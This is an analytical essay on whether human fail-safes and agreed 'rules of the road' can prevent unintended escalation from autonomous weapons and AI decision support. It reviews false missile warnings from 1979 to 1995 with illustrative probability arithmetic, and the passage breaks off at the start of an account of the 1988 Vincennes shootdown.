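# Rules of the road and human fail-safes for autonomous weapons: can a human in the loop prevent unintended escalation?

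## Unintended escalation and the two proposed safeguards

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces also use software that detects threats, sorts intelligence and recommends responses but does not fire weapons itself. Both can be wrong, and an error near a rival's forces might start or widen a war that no leader had chosen. Governments and researchers have proposed two safeguards. One is a human fail-safe, a person who must approve the machine's actions or who can stop them. The other is a set of "rules of the road" that rivals agree on in advance to govern how their units behave when they meet.

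A hypothetical encounter illustrates what each safeguard would have to do. An uncrewed patrol vessel from country A is shadowing a frigate from country B in waters that both countries claim. The frigate turns hard to port to avoid a fishing boat. The patrol vessel's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and fires, killing two sailors. B's government now has to decide why the vessel fired. A's leaders may have ordered the shot as a warning, an officer ashore may have panicked, or the software may have misread the turn. B can't settle the question from A's statement that the shot was an accident, because A would say that in any case.

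*AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this ambiguity and acknowledges that it is old, since human crews also stray from their leaders' wishes. An uncrewed vessel adds to the ambiguity because, even if the machine worked exactly as its builders intended, B cannot tell whether anyone in A wanted this shot. A human captain can also work out what a loose order such as "hold our claim without starting a war" requires in the circumstances, whereas a rule-based control program applies the rules its programmers wrote, whether or not they still make sense.

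### Routes to a war nobody chose

Escalation is unintended when one side starts or widens a conflict without its leaders meaning to. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) gave an early account of how automation affects this risk. They know of no war that began by accident, which is somewhat reassuring, but they do find past cases of unintended escalation in crises and ongoing wars.

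The simplest route to unintended escalation is an accident, in which a malfunction, human error or loose control over forces produces an act that nobody in authority chose. The patrol vessel's shot is one example, and Horowitz and colleagues give another from nuclear forces. After the Cold War, Russia stopped aiming its missiles at American targets, but it reportedly programmed them to return to those targets if launched without a flight plan. A missile launched by mistake would then head for the United States.

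A war could also begin with a deliberate act that crosses a threshold the actor did not know about. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a regional headquarters without knowing that its communication lines also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. The strike looks to the enemy like the first step of a disarming attack. Horowitz and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation. They also warn that an autonomous weapon might hit such a shared network even though nobody chose it as a target, and that a cyber tool might spread into one by accident.

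Unintended escalation can also result from a false warning, when sensors or analysts report an attack that is not happening and a leader responds to it. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. If Soviet leaders had retaliated, they would have done so deliberately but on the basis of a false belief. Requiring a human to make the launch decision does not address this kind of error, because the human is the one who acts on the false warning.

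Horowitz and colleagues also describe "catalytic escalation," in which a third party hacks one state's system and uses it to attack another. The victim sees the same shot as in the opening encounter, but a third party could also be responsible for it.

### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can stop it, because nobody is watching or no radio link reaches it.

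Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop or no person at all. The definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without an operator's input, even if an operator supervises it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates having a human in the loop with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" class, in which an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets. It also warns that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people who argue about them often mean different things.

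The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. Some defensive systems could hardly work without such autonomy. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explains in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that when a vehicle is under fire from a rocket-propelled grenade, a person has no time to see the threat, decide and press a button, and so can only supervise.

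In other cases, procedure determines the person's role. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The same aircraft could fly under either arrangement, and a military can change procedures much faster than hardware. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says that a revised American targeting doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which leaves open which decisions are critical.

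### In the loop, and dependent on the machine

A decision-support system is software that sorts data, raises warnings or recommends actions but does not attack. Most arguments about autonomous weapons don't cover these systems because a person still decides. But that person's only information about the situation may be a machine's output.

The Soviet system called Perimeter comes close to a pure case of a human in the loop with little independent information. Former officers disagree about how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Soviet command would have switched it on in a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure would then have looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system would have checked its communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set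 time, between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would have passed to duty officers in a bunker. No missile would have been launched without those officers, so they were in the loop in the strictest sense. But they probably would have known little about the war beyond the sensor readings and the silence from the General Staff.

Dependence can also build over years, as it did with VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed for the Kremlin. It tracked the balance of American and Soviet power and was meant to indicate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted what the leadership already feared. The program turned those reports into assessments that strengthened the fear, which then shaped the next reports. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders, many of them engineers by background, may have trusted the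 program's numbers more than they would have trusted a human analyst. In 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of its forces because it believed the exercise might be cover for an attack. People made every decision, and the program did not fire anything or recommend a particular shot.

Shanahan (2025), a lieutenant general who once headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the same problem is now spreading. He thinks states can fairly easily rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons. He finds it harder to contain AI in the surveillance, intelligence and conventional systems that inform a leader's understanding of events, because the leader may not know it is there. In a crisis, he writes, there may be "no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence". He offers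 no incident in which this has happened, and he says there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its output even when it is right. Training that makes operators more suspicious may reduce the first and increase the second, so a military has to decide which mistake it fears more. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry mainly about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more that their sensors will miss a real attack. American and Chinese planners could therefore disagree about whether the human check had worked when an operator overruled a warning.

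### Rules of the road

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, marking or a hotline, that lets rivals read each other's actions correctly. The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. CNAS lists four types of measure: communication and information-sharing, inspections and observers, rules of the road for military operations, and limits on readiness. Rules of the road are agreed norms for how military units behave when they meet. The usual model is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, and CNAS has proposed a counterpart for autonomous systems.

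Under an arms control agreement, states give up developing, producing, fielding or using a weapon or some feature of it. A complete ban is the strictest form. Rules of the road are less restrictive, since they leave a dangerous weapon in service and only limit what it does near other states' forces, but they are easier to check. A rival can use radar to see how close a vessel comes, but it cannot tell from outside whether the vessel's software can choose targets, so a ban on such software would be very hard to verify. Rules may also be easier to agree on. Scharre told the Harvard International Review that an argument over "to ban or not to ban" would not bring the major military powers on board, and that the useful question was what the United States, Russia and China could all accept.

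In the opening encounter, a rule on minimum distance might have kept the frigate's turn from looking like an attack. A hotline would have let A's leaders explain the turn within minutes. Neither safeguard would have made the software able to recognise a ship avoiding a fishing boat.

The record of such measures is mixed. India and China had agreements from 1996 and 2005 that discouraged firearms along their disputed border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020. Both sides mostly refrained from shooting, and CNAS thinks the agreed norms probably limited the deaths. That is plausible, though nobody can know how the clash would have gone without the agreements. The soldiers also knew the norm and could choose to follow it when provoked, whereas somebody has to program restraint into an uncrewed vessel beforehand.

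### The argument for a human fail-safe

Advocates of a human check rarely set out everything they are assuming. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machines err in ways that people may notice.
2. The person gets a chance to intervene before the machine's action takes effect.
3. The person has enough time to use that chance.
4. The person has evidence that does not come from the same machine.
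5. The person is willing to disagree with the machine.
6. The person has the power to stop the action.
7. So a person will often catch a machine's error before it causes a war.

Scharre supports the first premise, saying that people handle unfamiliar situations better than AI systems do and that involving them adds a layer of safety against accidents. AI has improved a good deal since then, but the premise depends on people making mistakes on different occasions from the machine, not on their being better overall. Someone who is usually worse than the software at classifying ships might still see that the frigate was avoiding a fishing boat.

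Premises 2 to 6 state five conditions for a human check to work. They are this reference's own summary, not an official standard, and later sections test them against cases. A person in the loop meets the first and last conditions by design, since nothing happens without approval. A person on the loop meets them only while watching, with a working link, and only if they can react before it is too late to intervene. Neither arrangement guarantees the other three conditions, which are time, independent evidence and willingness to disagree. Time depends on the speed of events, independent evidence on which other sensors and people the operator can consult, and willingness to disagree on what happens in that service to officers who wrongly overrule a system.

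### The argument against relying on it

The counter-argument accepts that the check often works in quiet conditions. Its premises are these:

1. The check matters most in a crisis, when an error could start a war.
2. A crisis shortens the time to decide, and with it the time to find independent evidence.
3. Short of both, people lean more heavily on the machine.
4. Fear of being too slow pushes commanders to let machines act first, and an enemy may jam the links through which a person could stop them.
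5. So under pressure several of the conditions fail together, and the check is weakest when it is most needed.

On the third point, Shanahan expects people to over-trust machines most when time is short, the situation is ambiguous and stress is extreme. On the fourth, CNAS notes that one reason to give a vehicle autonomy is to let it keep operating without a reliable link to its controllers, and nobody can recall a vehicle without a link. Horowitz and colleagues add that an operator may correctly judge that something is wrong and still be unable to take over, because years of automation have eroded the necessary skills.

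A good peacetime record is weak evidence of safety in a crisis, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on ordinary days each of the five conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five then hold about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If a crisis lowers each to 70%, all five hold only about 17% of the time. Because ordinary days vastly outnumber crises, a navy that kept careful records would see a figure close to 77% and learn almost nothing about the 17% rate in crises. Similarly, Horowitz and colleagues argue that a warning system may perform well for years and lull leaders into trusting it, although none of that experience bears on a real nuclear attack.

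They call keeping a human in the loop "not a panacea" and recommend automation that reduces false alarms and increases human control. Software that sorts sensor data quickly can save leaders minutes they would otherwise spend working out what they are looking at, and a clearer view of an adversary's forces can reassure them that no attack is coming.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, find much the same division six years later. Optimists expect AI to make early warning more accurate because it can process so much data. Pessimists reply that such systems will sometimes fail, and that nobody has the data to train them on nuclear war. Both can be right, because the optimists are mostly talking about average accuracy and the pessimists about one very rare case. In that case, as the 2019 paper points out, a country preparing to strike first may look just like one preparing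 to retaliate.

If the counter-argument is sound, someone has to make sure before a crisis starts that the operator will have time and independent evidence. Agreed rules could help with both. A minimum distance between vessels gives the operator ashore extra seconds to look, and a radio channel to the frigate's bridge provides information that the patrol vessel's software has not already interpreted. But an agreement between rivals will not make an operator willing to contradict what the software shows.

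## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 1995

Leaving the launch decision to a human protects against a false missile warning only if somebody recognises the error in time. American officers did so in November 1979 and June 1980, a Soviet officer in September 1983, and Russian officers in January 1995. Declassified papers document the two American alarms almost minute by minute. The Soviet and Russian alarms are known mostly from interviews and recollections, and specialists still disagree about how close either came to causing a launch.

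### How much time there was

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. A state that plans for it hopes to launch its missiles before an attacker can destroy them in their silos, so it has only until the warheads land to decide whether to fire.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and radars picked up the missile itself minutes later. Much of this data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's main command center, its backup in Maryland,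 and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. For submarine-launched missiles, the senators wrote only that the time could be short.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, gives more figures for the time available. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a land-based attack, and the big northern radars gave about 15. An older radar system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the coast. Robert Gates, who served on the White House national security staff and later ran the CIA, put the president's time to decide at three to seven minutes.

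Checking a warning also takes time. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, officers needed just under six minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. The table combines these figures and assumes that a real warning would take as long to assess as that false one did.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
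|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 25–30 | 3–7 |
| Assessment | 6–8 | 6–8 |
| President's decision | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| Left for everything else | 10–21 | none |

"Everything else" includes waking and briefing the president, sending and authenticating the order, and getting the missiles clear of their silos. Even the land-based column may overstate the time available. Hart and Goldwater point out that submarine missiles could wreck many of the ground sensors and command posts, so an attack that began with them would shorten the useful warning of whatever followed.

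At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, on an emergency conference call. Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had actually picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

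### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles apparently on their way. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, launch crews for the Minuteman land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. The Pentagon's duty director convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that would have included the president.

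The false data had entered the system at NORAD's computer, after the sensors. SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data on lines that bypassed that computer, and within a minute their officers noticed that it didn't match NORAD's data. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no submarine missiles. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that these and other discrepancies allowed the conference to dismiss the threat.

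By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on higher alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces received orders for a higher alert. It counts in Brown's favour that he wrote within two weeks and had NORAD's records, but he was also defending a system for which he was responsible.

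According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live display by a route nobody could explain. The press instead blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong training tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of money.

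Brown assured Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had removed any chance of a repeat. In the memo *False Events* (1980), the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a smaller error the following March, when NORAD convened a conference after a simulated target in a radar test was mistaken for a real one. The radar was not yet in service, so little depended on it.

Sources disagree on the date of one famous episode. Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute away from phoning Carter when a third call told him that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November. The hour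 fits June better, because SAC's first warning that month came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, whereas UPI (2019) reports that the November warning appeared at 3 a.m. in Colorado, which was 5 a.m. in Washington. On either date, officers at the command posts seem to have doubted the warning well before Brzezinski learned of their doubts.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD checked its communication lines by sending the other command posts a constant stream of filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

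Hart and Goldwater reconstructed what followed. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. NORAD had no screen that showed what its own equipment was sending out. SAC's controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. When the display cleared, the crews shut them down but stayed aboard. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

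Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit any pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts.

Parts of the response still went further than the assessment of the threat justified. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later describes the president's command aircraft taxiing into position for takeoff before a senior officer told the crew to hold. The Pacific Command's command aircraft took off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

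On 6 June NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings went out again. SAC crews started their engines for a second time, according to a White House memo sent to Brzezinski that evening, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Brown later wrote to Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again when tested, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

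Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step and starting an engine did not commit anyone to an attack. Peter Huessy, a defence analyst, relies on their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible if the senators meant missile launches and the GAO officials meant reactions short of a launch.

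The senators noticed some confusion after everyone had agreed that the data were false, and they wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that arrived just after the stray data. A clever attacker might even create a false alarm first.

### September 1983: Petrov's report

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, when the computer reported one American missile launch. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Physics Today recounts that Petrov suspected a false alarm and held to that view when the computer reported four more launches. He told the BBC in 2013 that he only had to reach for the phone, but "I couldn't move", according to a press article in the National Security Archive's files.

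Petrov then phoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that he doubted the alarm because five missiles were far too few for a real American attack and the early-warning radars had not detected any. The lack of radar detections was probably weak evidence in the first minutes. If Soviet radars resembled the American ones, which gave about 15 minutes' notice of a 30-minute flight, they could not yet have detected missiles that had just been launched. Chatham House notes that Petrov also knew the satellite system was patchy. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

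Popular accounts overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. Kania (2018) comes close to this in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* when she suggests that an officer who simply trusted the system might have brought on "worldwide thermonuclear war". Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and he could not have stopped the alarm, because the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically. At least three more command centres would have assessed it before the political leadership decided anything.

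Soviet planning in 1983 also made an immediate launch unlikely. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. It was developing an option to fire while warheads were still arriving, but even that option required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. According to Chatham House, Petrov's report may have averted a preliminary command, which would have unlocked the chain of command to prepare it for a launch order.

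Bringing Soviet missile forces to readiness would have fallen well short of a launch, but it would still have been dangerous. The Soviet leadership already feared a surprise attack, partly because of the VRYAN computer program, and American intelligence might have noticed the forces coming to readiness for no apparent reason. Nobody knows what the leaders would have done if Petrov, the duty officer, had confirmed the alarm. He made the right decision without knowing how they would respond.

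### January 1995: the Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than the research rockets Norway usually fired and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. Russian radar crews in the far north saw what looked much like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

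Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles would not have helped here. Russian officers had long feared that an attack might begin with a single missile, whose warhead would explode high above the country and blind its radars before the main strike.

The alert reached the electronic briefcases that President Boris Yeltsin and his senior commanders would use to authorise a nuclear launch. Published accounts generally say they had less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. Within that time, radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after it was launched. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time.

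Some writers consider this the most dangerous false alarm on record because it reached a head of state with the means of launch in front of him. Sceptics reply that the briefcase is a communications device, and that activating it connects leaders to a conference but doesn't bring any missile closer to launch. Relations with Washington were also fairly good that winter, and some suspect that Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, exaggerated the episode's seriousness. No public Russian record establishes how seriously anyone considered firing.

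### What a warning is worth

Petrov and his American counterparts were right to start from doubt, and a little arithmetic shows why. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a warning system gives one false alarm a year, that the chance of a real attack is 0.001 a year, and that the system detects a real attack 99% of the time. In an average year there will be one false warning and 0.00099 true ones. The chance that any particular warning is true is then

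0.00099 / (1 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.1%.

The sensor almost never misses an attack, but 999 of its 1,000 warnings are false because real attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. One false alarm a year is a reasonable assumption, since Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980.

A second, independent sensor that also detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1% of false alarms would cut confirmed false alarms to 0.01 a year, while hardly changing the number of confirmed true warnings. The chance that a confirmed warning is true would rise to about 9%. Confirmation by the second sensor multiplies the odds that a warning is true by 99, the ratio of 99% to 1%.

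If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 0.1, a single warning is about 9% likely to be true and a confirmed one about 91%. A leader who dismissed a confirmed warning would then usually be wrong. But confirmed false alarms still occur once a century on average, and a leader would find it very hard to disbelieve one that came during a crisis.

If the second sensor has had time to detect the missiles and has detected none, the chance that the first warning is true falls to about one in 100,000 in quiet times, and to about one in 1,000 even in the crisis. American officers had this kind of evidence in 1979 and 1980.

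A second opinion helps little if it comes from the same data as the first. Suppose that an experienced and sincere analyst rechecks the first sensor's output and agrees with 99% of true warnings but also with 95% of false ones. The analyst's agreement then raises the odds that the warning is true by a factor of only 1.04, and in quiet times the warning remains about 0.1% likely to be true.

In November 1979, several command posts saw the same false warning on their screens at once. This could have felt like corroboration, but a single computer had supplied them all. In June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon also shared a source, and their screens disagreed only because a faulty chip was inserting 2s at random. If the fault had sent both of them the same plausible number, two of the three clues that revealed the error would have been missing.

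### Two kinds of sensor

The Pentagon calls its main protection against false warnings "dual phenomenology," meaning that two types of sensor that work on different physical principles should both confirm an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars detect a solid object in flight. Something that causes a false alarm in one, such as sunlight on clouds or a falling rocket body, will usually not cause one in the other.

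Independent sensors don't help an officer check a warning if the data from both come through the same computer. Hart and Goldwater found that only the satellites and the newer Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four command posts. The northern radars, which watched for land-based missiles, sent theirs only to NORAD. An officer at SAC could therefore compare satellite and radar data on a submarine attack without NORAD's help, but not on a land-based one.

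After June 1980, NORAD changed the filler messages so they no longer resembled an attack warning, and it installed a screen that showed what it was transmitting. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before sending crews to their aircraft. According to GAO, the fixes for the chip and the test procedures eventually cost more than $16 million.

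Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also require two AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, wherever it uses AI in nuclear operations. This would guard against a flaw in one system but do little against a bad satellite feed if both used it.

### Announcing launches

Independent sensors help less when a rocket really has been launched. In 1995 a satellite with a good view of Andøya would have confirmed the launch. The launches were also real on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet navy fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The range of possible impact points for one of them seemed to include the United States, and NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference. The sensors worked on both occasions, but the officers did not know in advance what the launch was for.

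A state can reduce false alarms by announcing its launches in advance. In 1995, Norway notified Russia and other countries of a launch weeks ahead through diplomatic channels, but the notice did not reach the crews watching the radar. The Russian authorities apparently failed to pass it on to the early-warning forces. Even a crew that had read the notice would not have known the launch day, because the scientists had to wait for suitable conditions and the notice therefore gave a period of several weeks.

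Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile tests through dedicated centres, but the agreement did not cover a Norwegian research rocket. Under a better arrangement, Norway would have sent its notice straight to the warning centre, required an acknowledgement, and repeated the notice on the day of the launch. Officers would still have to compare the flight with the notice, since an attacker could announce a research launch as cover. That comparison would distinguish a single rocket on the announced path from a large salvo.

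A false warning on one side can also lead the other side to raise its alert. In June 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American crews preparing for takeoff and raise their own alert, which would seem to confirm the original false warning. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones. The engine starts therefore can't be assumed harmless, because a step that SAC can reverse may still prompt one that Moscow doesn't reverse.

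A hotline might help with that if the two sides use it to explain themselves, which they did not do in 1979. Five days after the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States took almost three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought an earlier draft of the reply was gratuitously insulting. He was also disturbed by how complacent his colleagues had become about false alerts, which he said were not rare.

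### Whether to give up launch on warning

The most thorough safeguard is to abandon plans to launch before warheads land. A false warning could still cause alarm and aircraft movements, but it could not set off a launch, because the explosions needed to justify one would never come. In the arithmetic above, waiting for explosions adds another source of evidence, one that almost never falsely confirms an attack.

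Odom argued for something like this in June 1980, days after the chip failure. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he compared American nuclear plans with the German and Russian war plans of 1914, which set enormous forces moving and could not be reversed. He wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond at a time he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

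The objection is that waiting would weaken deterrence. If an attacker knows that the United States will not launch its silo-based missiles before an attack hits, a first strike looks more attractive, because it might destroy much of the retaliatory force, kill the president and cut communications with the remaining forces. Launch on warning removes that temptation because the attacker would be hitting empty silos. Odom's own memo gives the objection some support, because he doubted that the national leadership would survive a Soviet strike on the command system of the time.

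Critics of launch on warning usually reply that an attacker cannot destroy missile submarines at sea, so a devastating retaliation would follow even if every silo were lost. They argue that launch on warning therefore adds little deterrence, and that better-protected communications could add as much without risking an accidental war. Huessy and others deny that American land-based missiles are on a hair trigger. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and later a leading critic of American nuclear posture, argued that once American war plans included an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s, it weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that an attack had taken place.

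The disagreement is over whether launch on warning deters attacks that submarines alone would not. If confirmed false alarms occur once a century and a president would fire on one in twenty of them (both numbers are again invented), launch on warning has a 0.0005 chance of causing an accidental nuclear war each year. If accidental and deliberate wars are equally bad, giving it up is worthwhile unless doing so raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.0005. Nobody can measure either probability. Still, the case for giving up launch on warning is strong for a country with survivable submarines and robust communications, and weaker for one that keeps nearly all its weapons in silos.

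Some ways of giving leaders more time to decide are dangerous. Depp and Scharre explain that the Soviet Union designed Perimeter partly to spare its leaders a hasty decision, since they could wait if retaliation was assured. They add that the system made it easier for a nuclear war to start by accident.

### From "a person caught it" to "a person will catch it"

After the alarms of 1980, Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday produce another false alert, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. The four incidents prove much less than he claimed.

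Four successes are a small sample. If people failed to catch 53% of such alarms, they would still catch four in a row about 5% of the time, so the record cannot rule out a failure rate that high with the usual 95% confidence. For less serious alarms, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America, and none led to disaster. By the same reasoning, the failure rate for those was probably below about 2%, but few of them involved anything close to 200 missiles on a screen.

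The sample is also biased, because a failure might have left nobody to write about it. Suppose officers faced four serious false alarms and had an 80% chance of recognizing each one. They would have about a 41% chance of recognizing all four. If the chance for each alarm were 99%, the chance of recognizing all four would be about 96%. If every mistake led to a nuclear war that left no historians, any surviving historians would see a perfect record in both cases, and could learn very little from it about whether the true figure was 80% or 99%.

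Not every failure to catch a false warning would end in nuclear war, and partial failures leave evidence. Aircraft took off in 1979 and 1980, and on Gates's account a national security adviser was a minute away from waking the president. How people caught each error is therefore more informative than the fact that they caught it. The direct lines from the sensors in 1979 were designed into the system, so a planner can reproduce them. It was closer to luck that the 1980 warning showed random numbers and the 1983 warning showed an implausibly small attack.

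The political setting also helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that officers were sceptical from the start in November 1979 because tensions were fairly low. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the American alarms, argues that they could have gone much worse during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Petrov is the main counterexample, since he doubted his computer during one of the tensest months of the Cold War.

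But Petrov's doubt depended partly on knowing that his system was poor. Better satellites would have produced fewer false alarms, but they would also have given him less reason to question the next one. Depp and Scharre add that nobody can realistically watch a machine work correctly for hours and then spot the one time it is wrong. Kania suspects that many officers in Petrov's position would have believed the warning, and researchers have since run experiments based on his dilemma to measure how many people would.

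## Air-defence shootdowns: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades. In wartime they track real aircraft every day, whereas a missile-warning officer may see one serious alarm in a career. Radar detects an object, software tracks and labels it, and the crew has seconds or minutes to fire, hold fire or stop the system from firing. Two well-documented disasters had opposite causes. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread accurate data and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, the American Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet and an American one, its crews did not overrule it, and both jets were shot down.

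### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

In 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. American captains had since received clearer orders that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. They had also heard that Iran might try something unusual over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes this background in a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

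On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, turning hard at 30 knots with one of its guns jammed. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a path towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system, which combines a long-range radar with computers and displays, tracked the airliner throughout its flight.

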